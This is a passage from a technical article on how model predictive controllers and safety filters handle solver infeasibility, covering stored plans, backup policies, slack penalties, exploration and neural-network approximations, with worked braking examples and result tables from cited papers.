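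|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Solved | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.107, from the new plan |
| 1 | No solution | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.206 from the plan, −0.051 correction |
| 2 | No solution | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.204 from the plan, −0.077 correction |
| 3 | No solution | 0.20 | 0.375 | −0.191, from the terminal controller |
| 4 | No solution | – | 0.29 | −0.147, from the terminal controller |

The proof holds whatever the reason the solver failed, so it also applies to the stored plan when the solver runs out of time. The proof assumes a limit on the disturbance, including model error. The software can test that assumption by comparing the measured state with the stored plan. The deviations in the table are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. A deviation of 0.25 would have shown that the disturbance had exceeded the assumed limit.

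In the wet-road example from the first section, the solver reported "infeasible" after about 0.9 seconds of full braking. By then the car was moving 0.9 m/s faster than any model in the uncertainty set predicted. The stored plan was to keep braking fully, which was still the best action available, but the proof no longer applied.

For plants with no ready-made terminal controller, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a robot with two processing units. One follows the last plan and keeps trying to solve the problem from the current state. The other computes a route from the end of that plan to a state where the robot can rest. If the solver fails $N$ times in a row, the robot reaches the end of the plan and takes this route. The paper proves that the robot never breaks a constraint if it can reach a resting state from anywhere in the terminal set within a fixed number of steps. Once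 the robot is at rest, the controller can try again, and in some tests the robot then completed the task.

That assumption is hard to meet with a learned terminal set. A controller of this kind still broke constraints in some runs of the arm tests by Lunardi and colleagues described earlier.

### Switching to a separate backup

The stored plan's corrections depend on a measurement of the state. If a camera supplies that measurement and becomes unreliable, the controller needs a backup that works without the camera. Sinha and colleagues build one into their fallback-safe MPC. They define a recovery set as a set of states in which a simple policy keeps the plant safe using only the sensors that still work. For a drone, resting on the ground with the motors off is one such state, because it doesn't need a camera there to avoid midair collisions.

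At every step the controller optimises two sequences of actions, a normal one based on the full state estimate and a fallback that uses only the sensors that would remain if the camera failed. The fallback must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The controller changes its normal actions only as much as it must to keep a fallback available, so a delivery drone would avoid places from which it could only come down in trees or on a road. A monitor of the camera's reliability triggers the fallback, because the solver may still find solutions when the position estimate is wrong. The method assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate.

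Other filters start from a fixed backup policy, such as braking or moving to an empty lane. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. Model predictive shielding simulates the main controller for one update interval, followed by the backup. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a safe terminal set, the main controller acts; otherwise the filter applies the backup. Gatekeeper runs the same test for many possible times of switching to the backup and lets the main controller continue if any of them passes. Backup CBF turns the simulated backup path into barrier constraints, then solves a quadratic program for the allowed action closest to the one the main controller proposed.

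Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the main controller in every state where shielding does, and in every state where Backup CBF leaves the action unchanged, apart from some on the edge of that region. They measured the difference in two simulations, averaging the results of each over five trials. In the first, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor passed repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drove along a five-lane road with a clear lane ahead.

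| Filter | Main controller in charge, corridor | Reached the goal | Main controller in charge, road | Average computation, corridor / road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, tests run in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

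With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. Both check only whether the backup would work now or one step later, so they reject states where it would be safe to continue for several seconds and then switch. With gatekeeper, the robot hid in the pocket during the first pass, then left and reached the goal. On the road, the first two filters moved the car to the backup lane even though its own lane was clear.

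The gatekeeper certificate covers only one sequence, including the time under the main controller. If a later test fails because of model error, switching to the backup early may be unsafe, since nobody has tested the sequence with the earlier switch. Backup CBF still needs a solver, so engineers have to specify what happens when the solver fails. The backup policy is a natural choice, because the filter is designed to keep the plant in states from which that policy works.

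All three filters depend on the model and the quality of the backup. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that a simulated run proves only that the backup meets the constraints for the length of the run. The filter may still have no solution later unless the backup meets further conditions, such as bringing the plant to a safe set and being able to keep it there.

A backup can also cover errors that come from simplifying the problem. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a filter that finds a candidate action by solving a quadratic program with linear approximations of the real constraints. These approximations can make the program infeasible even when the real problem has a solution. The filter therefore tests each candidate against the exact constraints and uses a backup if none passes. The paper proves that the backup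 always passes, unlike an earlier filter that makes an emergency stop without such a guarantee.

### Relaxing constraints at a price

With slack variables, the solver returns an action even when the original constraints conflict. Physical limits must remain hard constraints, because a vehicle can't carry out a plan that requires more braking force than its brakes can supply. Which of the other constraints the action violates, and by how much, depends on how the objective function penalizes slack.

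Suppose that a car must brake at $r$ or more to satisfy a safety condition, its brakes can deliver up to 6 m/s², and a learned driver proposes coasting. With a linear price $\rho$, the filter solves

$$\min_{a,s}\; a^2 + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + s \ge r, \;\; 0 \le a \le 6, \;\; s \ge 0.$$

If the penalty weight on slack is too low, the filter allows a violation that the brakes could have prevented. At a braking level of $a$, easing the requirement slightly lowers the first term at a rate of $2a$, which is never more than 12. With a weight above 12, using slack therefore increases the total whenever the brakes can meet the requirement. This is called an exact penalty because it gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met.

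| Penalty on slack | Required braking 4 m/s² | Required braking 6.67 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| $6s$ | Brakes at 3, slack 1 | Brakes at 3, slack 3.67 |
| $13s$ | Brakes at 4, slack 0 | Brakes at 6, slack 0.67 |
| $100s^2$ | Brakes at 3.96, slack 0.04 | Brakes at 6, slack 0.67 |

Only the exact penalty in the second row gives zero slack whenever the original problem is feasible. The quadratic penalty leaves a little slack, as in the race-car filter described earlier. In general, the penalty weight has to exceed the constraint's multiplier, which measures how much the objective would fall if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Because multipliers change with the state, engineers need an upper bound on them over the whole operating range.

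Conflicting constraints also need an order of importance. In the earlier case, an obstacle requires braking of at least 5 m/s² and a lorry close behind allows at most 3 m/s². If the linear penalties for violating the two constraints are equal, every braking level from 3 to 5 m/s² has the same total slack, so the filter selects the gentlest, 3 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle. Doubling the obstacle penalty raises the braking to 5 m/s². But if the lorry constraint appears at ten steps of a plan and the obstacle constraint at only one, the total penalty for ten small lorry violations can exceed the penalty for the single, more important obstacle violation.

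Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) replace trial-and-error penalties with a strict ranking in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*. They separate physical limits, which the controller may never relax, from limits it may relax only when necessary. The controller minimizes the violation of the most important relaxable limit first, then that of the next, and so on. Listed from the most important limit to the least, violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 therefore rank ahead of 0.10, 0.011 and 0, because the second entry is smaller and the third counts only when the first two are equal.

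When a controller reports no solution, it can relax its less important limits first. Vada and colleagues calculate a set of weights before operation that gives the same result as solving one problem per limit, for every state from which relaxing these limits can restore a solution. During operation, one linear program finds how far to relax each limit, and the usual quadratic program finds the action. They tested the method on a simulated refinery column that separates petrol from diesel, where they ranked limits on product quality and production above energy use. They warn that with ordinary soft constraints there may be no penalty weights that enforce a strict ranking from every starting state, so alarm and shutdown limits should go in the ranked group.

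Ranking also helps the plant recover. Vada and colleagues give limits late in the plan priority over the same limits earlier on. After one step, the old plan shifts forward and leaves a new last step that needs no violation. The controller therefore meets the highest-ranked limit there, and the violation-free part of the plan grows at each solve until no violations remain. The proof assumes an exact model and a state that stays within a bounded region.

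### Steering back to the solvable region

Slack guarantees an answer, but that answer may leave the plant outside the region where the original problem is solvable. To address this, Wabersich and Zeilinger, in their paper on predictive barrier functions, start from a filter that solves two problems at each step. The first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible. The second finds the action closest to the one the learned controller proposed, using no more than that amount of slack. If the original problem is feasible, the smallest slack is zero and the second problem gives the same answer as the original. The first problem depends only on the state, so the computer can solve it while the learned controller is still choosing its action.

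In this simple version, the total slack need not fall from one step to the next. The predictive barrier function tightens the state limits slightly at each later step of the plan and uses a control barrier function to measure how far the plan ends from a safe terminal set. A large weight on this distance favors plans that end close to the set. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the total then falls at every step while the plant is outside the solvable region, so the plant moves back towards it. The proof requires the terminal barrier function to be valid for the states where plans end, and it assumes that no new disturbance arrives during recovery.

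Adding slack to the constraints removes the "infeasible" status, so software has to log the slack itself. For each solve, the log should include the size of each slack, its constraint and the planned step at which it occurs. An alarm threshold has to be above the solver's tolerance and, with a quadratic penalty, above the small slack that appears in normal operation. With a predictive barrier function, a rise in total slack between steps means that a new disturbance has arrived or the model is wrong.

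*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) uses slack in this way for a simulated robot that balances on a ball. The planner surrounds each moving obstacle with a margin for errors in predicting its path, and treats the enlarged obstacle as a soft constraint. Nonzero slack means the planner could not keep the full margin, and Vu and Nguyen count the instants when this happens. If the solver doesn't converge, the robot keeps its previous plan. The margins removed all collisions in 30 scenarios with randomly crossing obstacles, but only reduced them in an endless run among three roaming obstacles. In such a run, the robot could still collide even if the planner always found a plan.

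### Stopping or handing over

Stopping is a safe response only if the plant can stop and is safe once it has. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A ball-balancing robot has to lean to slow down, and it falls over if its motors switch off. Sinha and colleagues note that landing a drone can create new hazards, and that several earlier designs assumed without proof that handing control to a person is safe. If a driver needs two seconds to take over a car at 20 m/s, the car travels 40 m in that time, so the controller still needs a valid plan for those two seconds.

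Even a harmless standstill can keep the plant close to the hazard. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that carried objects past charged batteries. An object that came close to both terminals of a battery could short-circuit it. The researchers compared four responses to a filter's rejection of a risky movement. Holding cancelled the commanded movement, so the arm stopped instead of repeating its last action. Retreat moved the object away from the terminals. The other two looked for a safe movement close to the original command, one by testing a fixed list and the other by solving a barrier problem. The researchers ran 192 episodes for each response, and the table shows the results for a filter that rejected movements close to both terminals.

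| Response to a rejected movement | Task completed | Came close to both terminals | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Small change, barrier problem | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Small change, fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding lowered task success by 28 percentage points compared with retreat and was no safer. The filter intervened ten times as often, probably because the arm stayed still and the learned controller kept producing similar movements. The small changes to the action kept the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where it often came too close. The barrier problem also had no usable answer in 9% of interventions, and the arm then held its position. The pattern was the same with two other rejection rules. Cao and colleagues measured distances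 in a simulator and did not model the electrical fault, but the comparison shows that changing an action as little as possible, which is the usual aim, can be a poor fallback near a hazard.

### Matching the response to the cause

The fallback has to start before anyone knows why the solver failed. The cause determines how engineers can restore a solution, but diagnosing it can wait until the plant is in a safe state or the computer has spare time.

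| Cause | Evidence | First response | What restores a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much model uncertainty | The problem is feasible for the nominal model alone | Finish the stored plan | More data or a tighter valid error bound |
| Conflicting limits | The problem is infeasible even for the nominal model, and the conflicting constraints include a requirement that could change | Finish the stored plan, or relax limits in order of priority | Changing or removing a requirement, or a better barrier function |
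| State outside the solvable region | The nominal problem needs slack in essential state limits, or the plant has left the band around its plan | Use a backup that is valid from this state, or steer back with a predictive barrier function | Returning to the region, then correcting whatever pushed the plant out |
| Solver fault | The infeasibility certificate fails its check, or a slower solver finds a valid plan | Finish the stored plan | Better scaling, more time or another solver |

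Solving the nominal problem helps identify the cause of infeasibility, as the car with uncertain brakes shows. With 30 m left, the robust problem is infeasible, but a car with the nominal deceleration of 7 m/s² needs only 28.6 m to stop, so uncertainty is the cause. With 24 m left, no brakes in the learned range are strong enough, so more braking data can't help. If the comfort rule causes the conflict, the remedy is to drop that rule. The nominal problem is only for diagnosis, because its solution has no margin for model error.

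Causes can occur together. For example, a false error bound can let the plant drift out of the solvable region, and the operator then has to deal with the state before the bound. More data removes the infeasibility only when excess uncertainty causes it. Data collected after a disturbance or a false bound doesn't return the plant to the solvable region, though it may help engineers prevent the next failure.

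### Exploring until the filter has a solution

If uncertainty is the cause and no backup exists, the controller may have to learn while the plant is moving. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, propose a way to do this with a barrier filter and a Gaussian process model. For each action, the model gives a lower and an upper limit on $\dot h$, the rate of change of the barrier. The filter normally accepts only actions whose lower limit satisfies

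$$\dot h_{\text{lower}}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. When no action passes, the controller applies the action with the highest upper limit, which is the one that would be safest if the model's uncertainty turned out in its favour. After a short interval $\Delta t$, it adds a measurement of the plant's response to the model and tests the filter again. Exploration starts as soon as the best lower limit falls to the threshold, because waiting for the program to become infeasible would leave the controller with no defined action.

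The method assumes that the real plant always has an action satisfying the barrier condition with a margin of $\epsilon$, so the controller only has to find it. This assumption fails at higher speeds for the car with the barrier $d - 1.5v$ and limited brakes, so exploration could not make the car's filter reliable.

Capone and colleagues prove safety by comparing two quantities. One is the number of measurements, $\Delta N_{\max}$, after which the model must be accurate enough for the filter to have a solution everywhere in the safe region. The other is the shortest time in which the plant could reach the edge of that region. Let $L_{\dot x}$ be the highest speed at which the state can change, and $L_h$ the largest change in $h$ per unit of change in the state. The quantity $\alpha h$ can then fall by at most $\alpha L_h L_{\dot x}$ per second. The plant needs at least $\epsilon/(2\alpha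 L_h L_{\dot x})$ seconds to get from $\alpha h = \epsilon/2$ to the edge, so the controller collects enough data in time if

$$\Delta t < \frac{\epsilon}{2\,\alpha\, L_h L_{\dot x}\,\Delta N_{\max}}.$$

The theorem as printed has the inequality reversed, but its proof needs short intervals. An earlier version, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), sets the interval directly by dividing the shortest time to the edge by the number of measurements.

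For example, if $\epsilon$ is 2 and $\alpha h$ can fall by 20 per second, the plant could reach the edge in 0.05 seconds. If the model needs 1,000 measurements before then, they must be less than 50 microseconds apart. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the available time and at least quadruples the number of measurements in the bound, so the interval between measurements must be at least eight times shorter.

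The researchers tested the method on a simulated car following another vehicle and a simulated quadrotor. The car's controller started without a model of its dynamics, and the quadrotor's knew only part of them. Each had ten data points, used only to set the kernels. With a measurement every 10 microseconds, the car's filter always had a solution after about six seconds, and the quadrotor's after about two. Both systems stayed in the safe region throughout. They then ran 100 simulations of each system at several lower sampling rates. There were failures at low sampling rates, but fewer than when the controller explored with random actions.

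While the filter has no solution, the controller can't certify any of the actions it applies. The barrier value may fall during exploration, and according to the 2023 paper, the method puts exploration ahead of safety at such moments. The theorem guarantees only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the filter will recover before the plant has time to leave the safe region. This guarantee also requires that the plant start well inside the region and that engineers know limits on the plant's speed and on the norm of the unknown functions.

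The sampling rate is the biggest practical obstacle. At 100,000 measurements a second, the controller has 10 microseconds to measure how fast the state is changing, update the model and test the filter. The simulations also barely tested actuator limits, because the quadrotor's thrust could produce an acceleration of up to 15,000, against 9.81 for gravity. A stored plan or tested backup is therefore the better first response where one exists, and engineers can collect the missing data afterwards from a safe state.

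### Returning to normal operation

Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter can resume normal operation at the first successful solve, because every new plan includes a path to safety. With other fallbacks, the backup may have brought the plant to a state where one solve succeeds and the next fails, so the controller should confirm that the new plan passes the constraint check and ends in a safe set before leaving the backup.

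A successful solve also doesn't show that the cause of the failure is gone. In the MathWorks example, the problem became feasible again because the disturbance faded, and the same disturbance would cause the same failure again. If the plant left the band around its stored plan, the error bound is false, and later solutions have no guarantee until engineers replace the bound. Software can count failures over a longer period than a single plan covers. If the solver keeps failing soon after each recovery, the controller should take the plant to a safe resting state and keep it there until someone has found the cause.

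## Replacing the solver with a neural network without losing the warning

The warnings in the earlier sections come from a solver that runs at every step, but small hardware is often too slow to run one. In *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*, Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019) designed a predictive controller for the forces on a car's body, which has to run at least 50 times a second and ideally 100. On the car's 200 MHz control unit, a fast solver took 18.7 milliseconds on average, even when capped at 23 iterations. A neural network that imitates the solver took 1.8 milliseconds and used about a third of the memory. A lookup table of precomputed solutions would have needed 1.14 to 4.56 MB, but the unit had only about 1 MB to spare.

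In approximate model predictive control (MPC), engineers solve the control problem in advance for many states and train a neural network to reproduce the solutions.

### Why the warning disappears

A network is a fixed formula, so it returns an action for every state, including states where the solver would find none. Its training data usually leaves out those states because there is no action to imitate. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) sampled 10,000 states of two connected water tanks. Their solver found a plan for 6,372 of them, and they trained the network only on those.

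Suppose a solver finds the gentlest constant braking that stops a car from 20 m/s before it reaches an obstacle, with a limit of 6 m/s². At a distance of $d$ metres, the required braking is $200/d$ m/s², so the car needs 4 m/s² at 50 m and 5 m/s² at 40 m. At 25 m it would need 8 m/s², which exceeds the limit, so the solver returns "infeasible". A network trained on the solvable distances, with its output clipped to the brake limit, might return 6 m/s² at 25 m. That is also the correct command at 33.3 m, where the car can just stop in time. Full braking is still the best action at 25 m, but the car will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the network's output gives no warning of the collision.

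Training a controller to avoid infeasible states, as in the feasibility-aware barrier training described earlier, makes them rarer but doesn't reveal when the plant has reached one.

### Testing each plan before using it

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train the network to output the whole planned sequence of actions instead of only the first. Software can then test the plan by simulating it once, which takes far less time than searching for a plan. The controller also keeps a stored plan that it already knows to be valid. At each step:

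1. It measures the state, and the network proposes a plan.
2. It simulates the proposal from that state and checks the limits on states and actions and the terminal set.
3. If the proposal passes, the controller chooses whichever of the proposal and the stored plan has the lower cost. If the proposal fails, it chooses the stored plan.
4. It applies the first action of the chosen plan.
5. It removes that action, adds one from the terminal controller at the end, and stores the result for the next step.

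The safety proof is by induction. The stored plan is valid at the start by assumption. If it is valid at some step, the chosen plan is valid too, because it is either the stored plan or a proposal that passed the test. The next stored plan is then valid by the shifted-plan argument for ordinary MPC. The proof makes no assumption about the network's accuracy, so the controller would be safe even if the network produced random numbers. The plant also converges to its target, because the controller never chooses a plan with a higher cost than the stored one, and the stored plan's cost falls at every step.

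Engineers can get a valid starting plan by starting the plant at rest, where one is easy to write down, or by solving the full problem in advance for a known starting state. They can also use the network's first proposal if it passes the test. If it fails, Hose and colleagues suggest applying the network's actions unchecked until a proposal passes, but the guarantee holds only from that point. Wang and colleagues object that finding a starting plan may require solving the original problem.

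Hose and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor and a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall. All runs started from states where the MPC problem had a solution.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Training examples | 0.9 million | 9.6 million |
| Valid proposals on new random states | 99% | 72% |
| Time for network and test | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
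| Time for the solver | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the test | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |

The solver times are high partly because the solver started each problem without a good initial guess. Even so, the network and test together were about ten times faster than a single solver iteration. This approach shifts computation to the design stage, where generating the quadcopter's training data took 4,100 core-hours.

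Without the test, about 15% of the quadcopter's runs broke a constraint. In one run, the network's proposals were valid for the first 0.6 seconds and then began to fail. The quadcopter followed them anyway and soon hit the wall. With the test, the controller used the stored plan for three steps and the quadcopter avoided the wall. A valid first proposal therefore doesn't make the network safe to use unchecked for the rest of the run.

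To an operator, one of these rejections means only that the proposed plan failed, not that the problem was infeasible. In the reactor, 99.9% of the switches to the stored plan involved a proposal that failed to lower the cost, and only 0.2% involved a broken state limit. In the quadcopter, 72.5% of the switches involved a broken state limit, or about 6% of all steps. Even on those steps, the stored plan was a solution. As long as the model is exact, the problem is feasible whenever this method rejects a plan.

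Checking the stored plan against the measured state, as described earlier for safety filters, would give a more useful warning. The published algorithm omits this check because the stored plan can't fail if the model is exact. Hose and colleagues leave model error to future work, so their guarantee of 100% safety assumes an exact model.

Software can also try to repair a failed proposal. Wang and colleagues solve a convex problem that finds the closest plan satisfying a linear approximation of the constraints, then repeat this up to ten times. Their network's raw outputs met the constraints 38.56% of the time, which rose to 99.92% after correction. Correction raised the average time from 0.04 to 1.33 milliseconds, compared with 140 milliseconds for the solver.

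The correction provably converges if a valid plan exists, the constraints are well behaved near it and the network's output is close enough to it. A failed correction could therefore mean that no valid plan exists or that the network's output was too far away. The tests used only the 6,372 states that the solver had already solved, so they give no evidence of what the correction does at the other 3,628, which are the ones that matter for a warning.

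### Designing the controller to tolerate imitation error

Engineers can avoid the run-time test if they know in advance how far the network's action can be from the solver's. They treat this difference as a disturbance and design the original MPC to withstand it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives such a limit from the spacing of the training data.

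Let $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ be the largest rates at which the solver's action and the network's action can change as the state changes. Suppose the network matches the solver to within $\epsilon_D$ at every training point. At a state a distance $r$ from the nearest training point, each action can have changed by at most its rate times $r$, so

$$\text{imitation error} \;\le\; (L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}})\,r + \epsilon_D.$$

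Their main example is a simulated reactor with four state variables. The MPC tolerates an error of 0.05, which is 10% of the input range. With $L_{\text{MPC}} = 3.15$, $L_{\text{NN}} = 3.5$ and $\epsilon_D = 0.01$, every state must lie within $0.04/6.65 = 0.006$ of a training point, which required 6,417,883 points. The researchers then ran the network from 100 starting states for 160 steps each and found no constraint violations. The largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the limit. The network took 0.59 milliseconds on average, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the solver.

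Under the theorem, the network keeps the plant within its limits "almost surely", meaning with probability one, if several conditions hold. One is that the states where the solver's action does not vary smoothly with the state have zero total volume. For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on either side may steer left from one position and right from another a centimetre away, so the steering has no finite rate of change where it switches. The theorem also requires random noise with a continuous distribution, so that the plant has zero probability of landing exactly on one of these states.

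Each state also needs a nearby training point in the same smooth region. In the car example, a nearby point on the other side of the switch would have the opposite steering action. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that close spacing alone doesn't guarantee a nearby point in the same region, so the result holds only if every state has one.

The least reliable number in the certificate is probably $L_{\text{MPC}}$, a maximum that the researchers estimated from the solver's behaviour at 10,000 sampled states. After training, the network's largest error on its training points was 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01. With that smaller error, the certificate holds for any $L_{\text{MPC}}$ up to about 4.6. The true maximum could still exceed 4.6 if the samples missed even one steep region.

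Tolerating the error also tightens the constraints of the original problem, so some states that the ordinary MPC could handle become infeasible. The reactor's MPC has to keep 0.05 in reserve at each end of an input range of 0.5, which leaves four fifths of the range for planning. In a second example, a drone that moves only vertically, the safety margins grow along the plan and, by the end of a 30-step horizon, remove 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range.

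The number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The four-state reactor needed the equivalent of about 50 points per variable. At the same density, a ten-state quadcopter would need roughly $10^{17}$ points. Hose and colleagues used about five points per variable for their quadcopter, which is possible because their safety proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

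With this method, any warning comes during design, when the tightened MPC problem may turn out to be infeasible from the states where the plant has to start, or the network may not reach the required accuracy. Once the plant is running, the controller has no equivalent of an infeasible status. If the problem is solvable from the starting state, which engineers can check by solving it once, the theorem guarantees that the plant stays in the solvable region as long as disturbances stay within their limit. If a larger disturbance later pushes the plant out of that region, the network continues to return actions and the operator gets no warning.

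Software could raise an alarm when the state is too far from every training point. But storing those points for the four-state reactor would take about 100 MB, a hundred times the memory available on the car's control unit.

### Training a second network on the dual problem

Zhang and colleagues train one network to output a plan and another to output multipliers for a companion problem, the dual. Any non-negative multipliers give a lower bound on the best possible cost, so a plan whose cost is close to that bound is nearly optimal. The controller uses the plan if it meets the constraints, the multipliers are non-negative and the gap between cost and bound is below a set limit. Otherwise it switches to a backup, which can be a cautious simple controller or the full solver.

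The researchers designed the networks to need the backup for at most 10% of inputs. In a test on a million random inputs, the gap exceeded its limit about 0.001% of the time. The networks never needed the backup during a 12-second lane change with a real car.

None of this tests whether the second network can detect infeasibility, because Zhang and colleagues assume that every problem has a solution. Their car problem always has one, because the constraints limit only the inputs and how fast they change, so holding the previous input satisfies them. A failed check therefore means that the network is inaccurate.

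The same calculation could prove infeasibility, however. Take the earlier car that must brake at 6.67 m/s² but can manage only 6, and let the cost be the square of the braking $a$. No permitted action costs more than 36. For a multiplier $\lambda$ on the safety requirement, the lower bound on the cost is

$$\min_a\; a^2 + \lambda(6.67 - a) \;=\; 6.67\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

With $\lambda = 12$ the bound is 44. Any braking that met the requirement would have an objective value of at least 44, but no permitted braking has a value above 36, so no solution exists. The exact optimum is $\lambda = 13.3$, but any value between about 7.6 and 19.1 also proves this. The network can therefore be quite inaccurate and still produce a valid certificate. If its multiplier falls outside that range, the test is inconclusive.

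For linear constraints, engineers could also train the second network to output the multipliers of an infeasibility certificate, and check them as described earlier. A solution exists if the first network's plan passes its test, and none exists if the multipliers pass theirs. If both fail, the answer is unknown. Proving infeasibility this way requires a convex problem, so it doesn't extend to most nonlinear plants.

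In *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control*, Gill and Li (2026) construct a network that solves the dual problem without training. Each artificial neuron holds one multiplier, and the network settles at the solution. They warn that an infeasible problem can make the network behave unexpectedly. For the same car, the two multipliers grow steadily without settling, at a combined rate equal to the 0.67 m/s² by which the constraints conflict. The output, however, settles at 6.33 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver and less than safety requires. An operator who saw only the output would miss the conflict, but software that tracked the multipliers would detect it. Gill and Li's remedy is to add slack variables to the state constraints, which stops the growth and leaves the slack as the only sign of the conflict.

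### Learning which states are solvable

A simpler approach is to train a classifier on the solver's status. *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (2023) labels each sampled state +1 if the barrier program is feasible and −1 if it isn't. It then adds the learned boundary to the controller as another constraint, to keep the plant in states where the program is feasible. The paper's guarantee requires the classifier to be 100% accurate, though according to the paper, lower accuracy may be enough in practice because the plant may never reach the states the classifier gets wrong.

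Errors in the two directions have different consequences. The braking car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the learned boundary is at 35 m, the car brakes 1.7 m earlier than necessary. If it is at 32 m, the car may brake too late to stop and hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. Engineers can shift the boundary towards caution, as Lunardi and colleagues did with their learned safe set, but too large a shift triggers the fallback in many solvable states.

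Accuracy matters most near the boundary between feasible and infeasible states. *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* (2023) makes this point about a learned penalty for infeasible states, where a larger penalty weight can compensate for errors deep inside the infeasible region. Its training data for that region comes from solving a version of the problem with soft constraints, which gives the size of the constraint violation. A classifier trained on the solver's labels also learns the solver's mistakes, such as when a nonlinear solver reports a solvable state as infeasible.

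In some problems, engineers can determine solvability exactly. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Piecewise Affine Systems with Feasibility Guarantees* (2024) covers plants that follow different linear equations in different regions. A network chooses the discrete part of the plan, and a linear program finds the rest. For a fixed discrete choice, the solvable states form a convex set, so if the linear program has a solution at every corner of a flat-sided region, it has one throughout the region.

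The stopping car's solvable states, those with $d \ge v^2/12$, also form a convex set. If the four corners with distances of 40 and 60 m and speeds of 0 and 20 m/s are all solvable, then so is every state between them. An infinite cost at a corner rules out only the discrete choice being tested at that state, since a different choice might work.

### Layers that always return a permitted action

Schoellig and colleagues list projection and robustness margins as ways for approximate MPC to satisfy constraints. A projection layer replaces the network's output with the closest point that satisfies the constraints. *OptLayer* (2017) solves a small quadratic program inside the network to do this, and also measures how far the original action violated the constraints. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer whose output always lies in the constraint set by design.

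That property assumes the set contains at least one point. If the set is empty, no closest point exists, and the result depends on how the software calculates the projection. Suppose an algorithm projects onto the same car's two conflicting requirements in turn. The value alternates between 6.67 and 6 m/s² until the algorithm reaches its iteration limit. If the brake limit comes last, the layer returns 6 m/s², which looks like a normal command. The layer should also return the remaining difference of 0.67 m/s², because it shows the conflict.

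*OptLayer*'s measure of violation can't replace this warning. It shows how badly the network's proposed action violated the constraints, and the network can propose a terrible action even in a state with many safe ones.

Some architectures can never return an infeasible status. *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (2019) uses an optimisation layer that has a solution for every state, then clips the result to the input limits. The controller therefore returns a permitted input even when every permitted input leads to a constraint violation.

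### Choosing between them

The timings below come from different plants and computers, so each is comparable only with the solver's time beside it.

| Method | What its "no" proves | Time (solver's time) | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each plan, keep a stored one | This plan fails in the model | 0.08 and 0.21 ms (430 and 1,592 ms) | The test rejects bad plans and the stored plan takes over |
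| Bound the imitation error | Gives no "no" during operation | 0.59 ms (20.73 ms) | No guarantee and no warning |
| Dual network with tested multipliers | No plan exists, if the problem is convex | 1.8 ms with Zhang and colleagues' optimality check (18.7 ms) | Bad multipliers fail the test, so the answer is "unknown" |
| Classifier of solvable states | Nothing by itself | One extra network evaluation | Can be wrong in either direction without any sign |
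| Correction towards the constraints | The correction failed from this starting point | 1.33 ms (140 ms) | May fail to converge |

For a plant with an accurate model and a safe starting plan, testing each plan is the most dependable choice because safety doesn't depend on the network. However, this doesn't tell the operator whether the problem is solvable. If the operator needs to know that and the problem is convex, testing multipliers is the only one of these methods whose finding of infeasibility matches the solver's certificate.

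Engineers can also run the solver in the background on states where the network's plan failed. For the quadcopter, one solve took about 1.6 seconds, or 16 control steps, so the quadcopter would have left the state before the result arrived. The result would be too late to trigger a fallback and useful only for later analysis.

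## Measuring how well infeasibility predicts danger

An operator who treats "no solution" as an alarm needs to know how often the alarm is right. A false alarm is a report of no solution while a safe action still exists. A missed danger is a "solved" answer when no safe action exists. Both terms depend on whether the plant itself has a safe action available, so a mathematically correct report can still be a false alarm, as with the car that had good brakes and 30 m left.

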